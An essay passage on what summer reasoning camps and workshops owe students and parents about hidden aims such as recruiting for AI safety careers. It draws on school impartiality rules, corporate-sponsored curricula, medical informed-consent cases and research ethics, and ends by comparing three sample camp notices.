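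The department does not ban teachers from giving their own opinions. It advises against this unless they are confident that it will not amount to promoting the view, because pupils tend to trust teachers and give their opinions extra weight. Teachers who share a view should not present it as fact and should point out that others disagree. They must never encourage pupils to join a particular partisan group.

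Teachers in England therefore have no general duty to disclose their politics. If pupils hear a fair account of the other side, the teacher's own opinion matters less. The department is stricter about outside organisations, and expects schools to find out about a visiting group's partisan views before it meets any pupils. In one of the department's examples, a group promises a balanced account of global trade and then promotes privatisation and deregulation. The school need not stop the session, but a teacher may have to correct the impression it left in a later lesson, and a student at a summer camp has no regular teacher to do this.

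The English rules may also miss what critics of the reasoning programs complain about most. The department treats the scientific evidence on climate change as fact and the choice of solutions as potentially political. By the same reasoning, a lesson on how a neural network learns would not be political, but a lesson on whether governments should slow AI development would be. Encouraging a student to make AI safety their career may not count as political, since a career in technical research need not involve changing any law or policy. A school could therefore comply with the Act while letting a visitor recruit students for AI safety careers.

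People disagree about how well the rules work. The guidance is non-statutory, as Schools Week's *Political impartiality guidance* explained when the guidance came out, and a union warned that it might make schools too cautious to discuss politics at all. O'Brien, in *Getting politics out of the classroom*, complains that schools break the 1996 Act without consequences. The government has kept the policy, and an education minister restated it in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026).

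### Selling and campaigning disguised as research

Market researchers have a rule that deals more directly with hidden purposes. If a caller asks someone to answer a survey about hospitals and then, after a few questions, asks for a donation to one, researchers call this "frugging", for fund-raising under the guise of research. The equivalent in sales is "sugging". Two professional bodies, the international ESOMAR and the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), forbid their members to do either. AAPOR also forbids political campaigning under the guise of research and condemns "push polls", in which campaigners phone large numbers of voters with questions meant to spread damaging claims about an opponent.

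The rule protects participants' consent, because someone who has agreed to answer questions has not agreed to hear an appeal for money. It still allows open fundraising and campaigning. Researchers also benefit from enforcing it, since fake surveys make people less willing to answer real ones. Families could likewise become less willing to use mathematics camps if they began to suspect all of them of recruiting for a cause.

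For critics of the reasoning programs, ESOMAR's standard is a better model than the FTC's rule on bait advertising, which fits badly because the organisers sincerely wanted to teach reasoning. ESOMAR expects its members to keep research separate from selling even when the survey is genuine, so a critic relying on its standard would not have to show that the teaching was a sham. But good teachers often change people's opinions, which survey interviewers are supposed to avoid doing, so a ban on pretexts would have to allow for ordinary persuasion in class.

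Another of the Department for Education's examples comes close to such a ban. A secondary school invites a women's group to teach the history of British feminism, and the group's website has a petition for compulsory gender quotas on company boards. The group may give the session, but the school should make clear that the group can't ask pupils to sign the petition during the visit.

### Youth Entrepreneurs

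Youth Entrepreneurs is an American nonprofit that teaches high-school students how to start a business. Charles Koch, the billionaire chairman of Koch Industries and a major donor to libertarian and conservative causes, founded it with his wife in 1991. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Youth Entrepreneurs Kansas and Missouri* explains that he had seen few people in his home town who could run companies profitably and for the good of society. In 2012 a poster for the course at a high school in Topeka, Kansas, read, "Do you want to make money?"

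Reporters later found that a team at the Charles G. Koch Foundation had wanted more than this. The team had exchanged hundreds of emails in an online discussion group that it left open to the public, and The Huffington Post's *Koch High* quotes some of them. Walsh (2014), in *HuffPost Story Details Koch-Backed Free-Market Education Program*, summarised the findings for people working in education.

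From November 2009 the team designed what it called a "free market and liberty-based course" for high schools. It wanted to turn students into "liberty-advancing agents" before they reached university and met what it considered harmful liberal ideas. Koch approved the first draft. The team tested the course at a private school in Wichita, where students learned from the practical examples but were less receptive to the openly ideological teaching. The team proposed adding the libertarian material to programs Koch already funded, including Youth Entrepreneurs, instead of launching a separate course.

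On a conference call in February 2010, the team also discussed what to tell schools. Its members decided that they could refer to the Koch Foundation but "wouldn't mention it unless someone asks", and that they would talk about state standards and better economics teaching instead. According to the minutes, they wanted to "steer clear from saying Koch Foundation".

Carson's limited duties for salespeople might permit this policy of answering only when asked.

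It is less clear how closely anyone followed the policy. Kevin Singer, then superintendent of Topeka's public schools, knew who was paying when he signed an agreement with Youth Entrepreneurs in August 2009, and he welcomed the help for a poor district. But he signed before the team began its redesign, so he could not have known the plan. Teachers also knew about the Koch connection, since they trained at Koch Industries' headquarters and had to read a book by Koch. A former student, Spenser Johnson, remembered seeing the Kochs' name and pictures at events but didn't feel the program focused on them. He enjoyed the course and said it taught him to keep going after a failure.

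Vernon Birmingham, the organisation's director of curriculum, rejected the accusation. "We don't try to push or drive ideology," he told the reporters, adding that most entrepreneurs believe in free markets, voluntary trade and property rights. A member of the foundation's team said the project had begun as little more than an exercise in managing a nonprofit. Kent Matlock, whose advertising firm had long worked for a Koch company, wrote in a letter published by The Huffington Post that the reporters had ignored what participants valued about the program. The Koch Foundation did not comment.

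The course materials make Birmingham's reply hard to accept in full. They included videos arguing that minimum-wage laws harm workers and that discrimination does not explain the gap between men's and women's pay. Taylor Davis, who taught the course in Topeka, said he presented the videos as one perspective and challenged students to consider both sides. But on one quiz, students had to mark the statement "International trade should be heavily regulated for the good of a country's economy" as true or false. A true-or-false question is a poor way to teach a subject that economists and politicians disagree about, and it would break the second Beutelsbach principle.

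The Koch team's private emails are much stronger evidence of a concealed aim than anything known about SPARC or ESPR, whose main funder published its reasons for supporting them. In both cases, though, students saw less of the purpose than the people who funded or ran the course. Koch's companies have since been more open about the connection. Koch Industries' *Students Learn Business Skills in High School Entrepreneurship Program* (2016) named the Charles Koch Foundation as the founder of Youth Entrepreneurs.

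Another organisation in the same network was open about its political aim. The Institute for Humane Studies, whose main funders were Charles Koch and his brother David, described its mission as advancing "a freer society", according to Florida Bulldog. In 2014 it started Liberty Rising, a program that rewarded teenagers and young adults with T-shirts, posters and games for watching its videos. A parent might object to these rewards, but could tell from the program's name what the institute was promoting.

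Davis showed some of the institute's videos in his Youth Entrepreneurs class. His students had signed up to learn about business, so the institute's openness with its own audience did not help them decide whether to take the course.

### Energy companies in the classroom

In October 2023 the Norwegian oil and gas company Equinor launched Wonderverse, a set of free resources for British schools. The main one is EnergyTown, a computer game in which pupils aged 7 to 14 manage a town's energy, housing and businesses until 2050. Equinor reported that Wonderverse had reached more than 81,400 pupils by July 2024, according to LBC's *Greenpeace condemns Equinor-funded computer game aimed at UK schoolchildren*. The company openly publicised the program as its own.

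Wonderverse's purpose was more contentious. Pioneers Post's *‘Social impact agency’ defends work in UK schools* (2025) reports that a science teachers' website had described Wonderverse as part of work to develop future recruits and "secure permission to operate" when fossil fuels were a sensitive subject. The text referred to Rosebank, an oilfield off Shetland that Equinor wanted to develop. The text has since been deleted, but DeSmog's *Shetland Schoolchildren Study in Classrooms Sponsored by Norwegian Oil Giant* quotes the same words.

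Mark Fawcett heads We Are Futures, the marketing agency that made the game. He confirmed that the agency had supplied the text but called it an error, and said Equinor's brief had never mentioned Rosebank or permission to operate. An Equinor spokesman denied that Wonderverse was part of a lobbying campaign and said the company wanted to interest young people in science and technology. Fawcett also said that 80 per cent of teachers had seen an improvement in pupils' attitudes to the importance of renewable energy.

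Even if the text was a mistake, the game's scoring can be checked. A journalist at Pioneers Post ran the town on oil and gas alone and scored higher than with renewables alone. The game's website also advised players who relied on wind and solar power to invest in something "more reliable", such as nuclear power, oil, natural gas or hydrogen. A pupil or teacher could not have learned how the game awards points from seeing Equinor's name on the first screen.

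According to Fawcett, Equinor also wanted to know whether the resources made pupils keener on energy jobs. This is close to what critics suspect of the reasoning camps, except that Equinor stood to gain commercially. Many parents would probably see nothing wrong with a company encouraging children to become engineers, and some would feel the same about AI safety, but they can only judge this if they know about the aim.

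Other sponsors have been harder to identify. HEATED's *The gas industry is sneaking into kids’ science classes* describes the Switch Energy Alliance, which supplies free energy lessons and calls its work objective and non-partisan. A science teacher asked its representatives at a conference who funded it. By her account, they avoided a direct answer, insisting only that it was not "Big Coal". HEATED found no coal money, but tax filings showed a $200,000 grant in 2023 from the foundation of Ovintiv, a large oil and gas producer. Switch did not respond to HEATED's questions. If the teacher's account is right, the representatives' answer was true but misleading, and a policy of disclosing funders when asked would have required them to name Ovintiv.

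### Which rules would suit a voluntary camp

England's balance rule depends largely on schooling being compulsory. Section 407 covers extra-curricular activities only if a school, or someone acting on its behalf, provides or organises them. The rule therefore doesn't cover a teenager who applies to ESPR independently, even though the camp takes place in England. *What's (not) political?* (2022) points out that schools have to be more careful than campaign groups. Families can decline a camp, so one that openly exists to interest students in AI safety could reasonably argue for its cause, much as a political party's youth wing does. English law already makes some allowance for declared commitments by letting faith schools teach according to their religion.

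Families have a different reason to expect balance from a camp that advertises general reasoning, since its students come to learn how to weigh arguments. The camp would not need England's detailed rules to meet this expectation, but its staff could borrow the practice of presenting their own views as contested.

Sponsor labels probably work better at camps than in schools, because a family that reads about a camp's funder can apply elsewhere, while a pupil who learns that an oil company paid for a lesson still has to sit through it. The label would need to state the funder's purpose as well as its name, because Singer knew about Koch but not what the foundation's team would later plan. Labels do little about slanted teaching, and experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that people may not discount biased advice enough even after a warning. Grist's *When plastic companies write the lesson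 plans* describes a lesson in which children compare plastic bags and then pretend to work for Dow Chemical. The children can hardly miss the company's name, but they may still learn little about plastic pollution.

A ban on pretexts suits a voluntary camp best because it applies even when no one is compelled to take part. Research codes protect adults who answer a pollster's call, even though those adults can hang up at any time. A camp that adopted the ban would have to either announce its recruiting aim in the invitation or keep recruiting out of the course. It could still invite students to a separate AI-safety event afterwards if it described the event honestly. Its mentors could not use conversations about a student's personal goals to assess the student as a possible recruit without saying so.

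Students will still ask about AI, and instructors should be free to answer. Teachers in England may explain what campaign groups stand for and tell pupils where to find out more, but they may not urge pupils to join one. An instructor at a general reasoning camp could do the same when a student asks about AI safety over lunch, and wait until the student has gone home to suggest applying for a job in the field.

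## What adults, teenagers and parents are owed

Doctors have had to work out in far more detail than teachers what people need to know before they agree to something. The bioethicist Nir Eyal lists the usual conditions in *Informed Consent*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The patient must receive the relevant information (disclosure), grasp it (understanding), choose freely (voluntariness) and be able to make the decision (capacity).

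A reasoning course can meet some of these conditions and fail others. An adult who pays for a CFAR workshop has the capacity to decide and chooses freely, but if nobody mentions the organisers' hopes, the course fails the disclosure condition. If the organisers explain their hopes in jargon, as CFAR did in its first 2016 mission statement, the course meets the disclosure condition, but participants don't understand what they were told.

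Consent may not be voluntary even when nobody makes a threat. Eyal describes a doctor who invites her patient to join a study she runs, and the patient worries that his care will suffer if he declines. A student might have a similar worry when a mentor who could later write him a university reference invites him to join an AI-safety project.

Offering free places is less of a problem. Bioethicists use "undue inducement" to mean an offer so attractive that it impairs a person's judgment, but Eyal notes that philosophers who have examined the idea think this is rarer than people fear. Most families can think clearly about a free summer camp if they know what its funders want.

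### Material facts in two medical cases

In February 1959 the surgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk with back pain. Spence had not told him that about 1 per cent of such operations lead to paralysis. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. Spence testified that mentioning the risk was bad practice, partly because it might deter patients from surgery they needed.

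In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit held that a jury should decide whether Dr. Spence had told his patient enough. The court called a risk material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant when deciding about the treatment. Doctors did not have to list every remote risk, or those everyone knows about, such as infection. But the court refused to let medical custom determine what doctors must tell patients. By the same reasoning, a camp could not defend its silence by showing that other camps say just as little.

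The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who was diabetic, had a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, believing that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean and that a caesarean was against their interests. The baby was injured at birth. The court held that the obstetrician should have disclosed the risk and explained why she preferred a vaginal birth.

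They also made the test more personal. A risk is material if a reasonable patient would care about it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Suppose the participant who went to CFAR in 2016 partly because it was separate from MIRI had said so when applying. CFAR would then have owed that person a plain account of the ties between the two organisations, even if no other applicant cared.

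The *Montgomery* judges required doctors to tell patients about material risks, even though patients can easily research treatments online. They took that easy access as a sign that patients can understand medical information, not as a reason for doctors to tell them less. Camp organisers could argue that families are free to look up a funder online, but the same reasoning may apply to them.

In *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that expecting a fact to change people's decisions is a reason to disclose it. They discuss a 1963 experiment in which researchers at a Brooklyn hospital injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. The researchers described the injection as a test of immunity and did not mention cancer, because they thought the cells were harmless and the word would alarm patients needlessly. For Bromwich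 and Millum, this worry suggests that patients might have refused if they had heard the word, and so should have been told. A camp director who leaves AI risk off a poster because the subject puts people off has the same kind of evidence that it matters to them.

Bromwich and Millum call the researchers' silence "fraudulent disclosure", although the researchers meant well. In their view, someone who asks for consent takes control of another person's decision by knowingly withholding a fact they have reason to think would affect it.

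### Why the medical rules transfer only in part

A surgeon who operates without consent commits battery, but a teacher needs no special permission to explain probability to a willing listener. Bromwich and Millum's account likewise applies when one person asks another to give up a right, such as the right not to be touched. Reasoning courses require less than that, but parents hand over the care of their child, adults pay several thousand dollars, and participants may talk about their inner conflicts with people they met that week. The case for borrowing medical rules is stronger for a ten-day residential camp than for an evening lecture.

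A disappointed family would also get very little from the law of medical negligence. Under *Canterbury*, a patient can win only if the undisclosed risk causes harm and a prudent person who knew of it would have refused the treatment. A student who takes up AI safety after a camp may be delighted, and one who ignores the subject has usually lost no more than part of a summer. A court might reasonably decline to intervene, but the organisers' moral duty to inform people applies when they ask for consent, before anyone can know how things will turn out.

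Parents depend almost completely on a camp's directors to learn what the directors hope their child will do, because they can't find this out from another camp or a textbook. For other information, they can compare several camps, whereas patients depend heavily on their doctors.

Education can also change people in ways that nobody can describe beforehand. Eyal mentions "transformative experiences", which alter what a person knows or values so much that they can't fully grasp the change in advance. Some students would describe a good summer camp this way. The organisers can't tell a 17-year-old how ten days there will change her, but they can tell her what they hope for. Bromwich and Millum make a similar distinction for drug trials, where a researcher can obtain valid consent if she discloses every risk she knows of and warns that there may be others, but not if she withholds a known risk.

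Three of their other cases help to settle what organisers can keep private and what they have to find out:

- A volunteer asks whether the researcher has ever cheated on her partner, because he refuses to support adulterers. She may decline to answer, as long as she makes it clear that she is declining. A camp instructor could treat a question about how she votes in the same way.
- A researcher accepts money in return for a promise not to reveal a drug's risks, and then openly tells volunteers about the promise. This does not excuse her, because she should never have made it. Likewise, a camp should turn down a grant if the funder wants its reasons for giving kept from families.
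- A researcher has not heard of a risk that most specialists know about. She has hidden nothing, but she has failed in her professional duty to know. A director who accepts $100,000 from a foundation without asking what it wants has been careless in much the same way.

A workable standard for education follows from these cases. Before people commit, organisers should tell them plainly any fact about the program's purpose, funding, selection or follow-up that a reasonable applicant or parent would probably care about. If organisers know that a particular applicant cares about something else, they should tell that applicant about it or say openly that they won't.

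### Concealed purposes in psychology experiments

Psychologists sometimes have a good reason to hide a study's purpose, because people who know that an experiment is about conformity may try not to conform. Athabasca University's *Principle E* reproduces the American Psychological Association's 1982 rule for such studies. Before starting, the investigator must determine whether the value of the research justifies the concealment and whether a method without concealment is available. The investigator must also give participants an adequate explanation as soon as possible. According to the university's commentary, the ethical dilemma is that people might have refused to take part if they had known the truth.

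Athabasca University's *Principle H* describes debriefing, the explanation given afterwards, as a chance to tell participants the study's real purpose, correct their misconceptions and undo any harm from the deception. Under the version of the American Psychological Association (APA) code that took effect in 2017, psychologists must also let deceived participants withdraw their data, and may not deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe distress. The APA was still revising the code in 2026, according to *Ethics Committee Presents*, the program for its August convention.

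A camp that hid its AI-safety aim would fail the test about alternative methods, because students can learn to estimate quantities and weigh evidence just as well when they know about that aim. The exception is an exercise that depends on surprise, such as a trick quiz on overconfidence.

Debriefing would also repair much less at a camp than in a laboratory. A volunteer who spent forty minutes in an experiment can have their data deleted and go home. If a camp director reveals on the last evening that she hoped to interest students in AI safety, she can't give them back the ten days or undo the long conversations in which a mentor helped them rethink their plans.

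The 2017 code has other rules that suit courses better. Psychologists who advertise a workshop must, as far as they control the wording, accurately describe its intended audience, educational objectives, presenters and fees. When a psychology course requires students to have therapy, the teachers who grade them must not provide it. CFAR's workshops for computer scientists were not therapy, and the code did not bind them. But the reason for the therapy rule still applies to them, because people speak less freely about personal difficulties to someone who is assessing them.

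### Parental consent and the student's assent

Parents who ask what a camp is for deserve a better answer than Jerry Canterbury's mother got from his surgeon. Canterbury was 19, still a minor because the age of majority was 21. His mother telephoned the surgeon before the operation and asked whether it was serious. By her account he answered, "not anymore than any other operation". The judges saw no reason why the surgeon could not have told her about the risk of paralysis, even if telling her son might have upset him.

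Even with a parent's permission, psychologists who work with someone too young to consent must explain what will happen, seek that person's agreement, called assent, and take their preferences into account. US federal rules for research on children require active agreement, so a child who merely fails to object has not assented.

Some doctors find the idea of assent confused, and Paul Baines, writing about medical research in 2011, called it incoherent. Critics like him argue that a child who can decide should be asked for real consent, and that adults should decide for a child who can't. The argument is strongest for young children. In England people can consent to surgery at 16, so it would be strange to ask for a 17-year-old's agreement to attend a mathematics camp only as a courtesy. She needs the facts to decide whether she wants to spend her summer this way, and her parents need them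 to decide whether to trust the adults running the camp with her for ten days.

Article 14 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) gives children freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and lets parents guide them in using it "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". Parents therefore have less right to direct a 17-year-old's opinions than a 7-year-old's. The Convention binds governments, not camps, and the United States has never ratified it, but the principle is useful. Parents who dislike AI safety can refuse to let their daughter travel, but they have a much weaker claim to stop her reading about it. Her freedom of thought doesn't justify an organiser misleading her parents about the trip, and a signed permission form doesn't entitle a mentor to press her about AI safety every evening.

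The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in 1988, a year before the UN adopted the Convention, that a list of children's rights leaves out much of what adults owe children, including kindness and attention, which no particular child can demand as a right. Young children also can't insist on their rights because they depend so much on adults. A student at a camp is older and can speak up, but she can hardly claim a right to learn about an aim she doesn't suspect, so it is more useful to give the organisers a duty to tell her.

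In a 1980 essay, Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", which adults hold in trust until the child is old enough to use it. Adults can violate it years before then by closing off choices. One of his examples was the Amish parents in Wisconsin who took their children out of school after the eighth grade.

Claudia Mills replied in 2003 that nobody can keep every future open, and that trying to would be bad for children. A girl who practises the violin for three hours a day gives up other things she might have been good at, but the practice opens a career she could not otherwise have had. If Mills is right, a camp doesn't wrong a student just by making one future more attractive, any more than a good chemistry teacher does.

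Feinberg's idea still implies that a camp should not ask a 17-year-old to sign a career pledge, turn down a university place or cut ties with friends who disagree. A student who leaves excited about AI safety can change her mind a few months later if she has made no such commitments.

### Three notices for the same camp

Suppose a free ten-day camp admits 30 students aged 16 to 19. Three of its twenty classes are about AI safety. The directors hope that a few students will make it their career, and a foundation pays for the camp because it wants more talented people in the field. The directors ignore interest in AI when they choose students, but afterwards they invite those who showed an interest to a separate weekend. They are considering three notices:

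- Notice A: A free camp for thirty students aged 16 to 19, with ten days of classes on estimation, probability, game theory and decision-making.
- Notice B adds: Three of the twenty classes are about AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.
- Notice C adds to B: We hope a few students will go on to work on AI safety. The Example Foundation pays for the camp because it wants more talented people in that field. Interest in AI does not affect who gets a place. Afterwards we invite students who showed an interest in AI safety to a separate weekend.

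| Notice | Adult of 19 | 17-year-old | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misleading | Misleading, and leaving is harder | Misleading, and the parent won't be there to notice |
| B | Nearly enough, if staff answer questions honestly | Not enough | Not enough, but gives a reason to ask |
| C | Enough | Enough, if staff explain it and ask for no commitments | Enough, if it reaches the parent |

Every sentence of Notice A is true, but its readers will probably assume that the organisers have no cause to promote. The directors know that this assumption is false and that some families would care. Omitting a class title would not matter much on its own, since no advertisement lists everything. Notice A would be fair if the directors had no interest in where students later worked and one instructor taught a single class on AI. SPARC's current home page resembles Notice A.

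Notice B, which is close to what ESPR told applicants in 2021, uses the term "AI safety". Because this is the name of a cause as well as a subject, an experienced adult may guess that the organisers care about it and ask them. A 17-year-old is more likely to see it as one more interesting topic beside game theory. She would not expect a mentor's questions about her plans to lead to an invitation in the autumn. Her parents may never have heard of AI safety as a career, and may not realise that foundations pay to find people for it.

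Notice C includes the information missing from Notice B. An adult who reads it and applies has little reason to complain if an instructor later argues for AI safety over dinner. A 17-year-old needs a little more, because she may not know what a "separate weekend" involves or how to turn one down. Someone should tell her that she can ignore the invitation and still keep in touch with the camp.

The main weakness of Notice C is that parents may never see it. Students usually find these camps themselves, on a forum or through a friend, and fill in the form alone. The directors should therefore send parents the same notice with the permission form, and name someone who will answer questions.

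If interest in AI did improve an applicant's chances, the directors would have to say so in Notice C. Some teenagers would then invent a passion for the subject, but keeping the preference secret would be worse for an honest applicant who writes two pages about prime numbers and loses a place without knowing why. The directors could ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as a project the applicant has already finished.

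### When to tell people

The facts in Notice C belong in the advertisement, where people can read them before they apply. Applying takes time, and teenagers often have to write candidly about their goals, so they should know the goals of the people who will read their answers. They may also turn down a summer job or another camp while they wait for a decision. If the directors have a good reason to delay, they should disclose the facts no later than when they offer a place, before the family accepts it or a customer pays.

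The directors may not know in March who will teach in August, or a new funder may join in June. In either case, they should send an update before anyone travels. If the change is important, they should also let people withdraw and get their fares reimbursed. CFAR faced something like this in 2025, when it explained its new approach to AI recruiting only after the first relaunched workshop had ended.

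Students should learn of the course's aim before the first class, but repeating the disclosure in class is still useful because a student who read the notice five months ago may have forgotten it. An instructor who is about to discuss AI can remind the class that she works in the field and name a well-informed person who disagrees with her.

### Unread notices and persuasive ones

Many people will not read even a good notice. Bromwich and Millum imagine Dawn, who volunteers for an asthma study. The researcher sends her a consent form as easy to read as an advertisement, but she gets bored within two minutes and goes back to daytime television. Later she tells the researcher that it all seems straightforward, and signs. Bromwich and Millum think Dawn's consent may well be valid, because she had a fair opportunity to understand and chose not to take it.

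A person must still understand what she is authorising, as *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* points out. Dawn has to know at least that she is joining a study. Similarly, an adult who skips the lines about the foundation but knows he is going to a residential reasoning course has probably consented to attend.

Organisers can't use this argument if they hide the aim deep in the terms and conditions. The *Montgomery* judges wrote that a doctor does not fulfil her duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information", or by routinely collecting signatures. Eyal adds that a form listing every serious risk can become too long to understand. Notice C has fewer than 100 words, so it would fit on a poster. The directors could link to the full grant agreement for anyone who wants it. Adults who don't care who pays can ignore all of it, just as patients can decline to hear about the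 risks.

Organisers should check that teenagers understand the camp's purpose. Before the camp, a staff member could phone each student and ask her to explain in her own words what the organisers hope it will achieve. If she says they want to improve her mathematics, the staff member needs to explain again. Each call would take ten minutes, or about five hours in total for 30 students.

A notice may also persuade people. An ambitious 17-year-old who reads that the organisers hope "a few students" will work on AI safety may want to be one of the few. She may also reason that if clever adults spend this much money on a problem, it must be important. A neutral notice would not have prompted either thought.

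This effect is real, but persuasion isn't what makes the other notices objectionable. The professional guidance quoted in *Montgomery* allows doctors to recommend a treatment as long as they don't pressure the patient to accept it. A student who reads Notice C at home can discuss it with her parents, look for counterarguments or choose another camp, and the attempt to persuade her is open, as the publicity test requires. If she reads Notice A, the same adults will try to interest her in the same cause after she arrives, when those things are harder to do.

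The directors can still choose less persuasive wording. They should state their hope once without arguing for it, and "some students" would sound less like a prize than "a few students". They could add that well-informed people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Showing the draft to someone who thinks AI safety is a waste of talent would also help, because that person will notice flattery the directors have missed.
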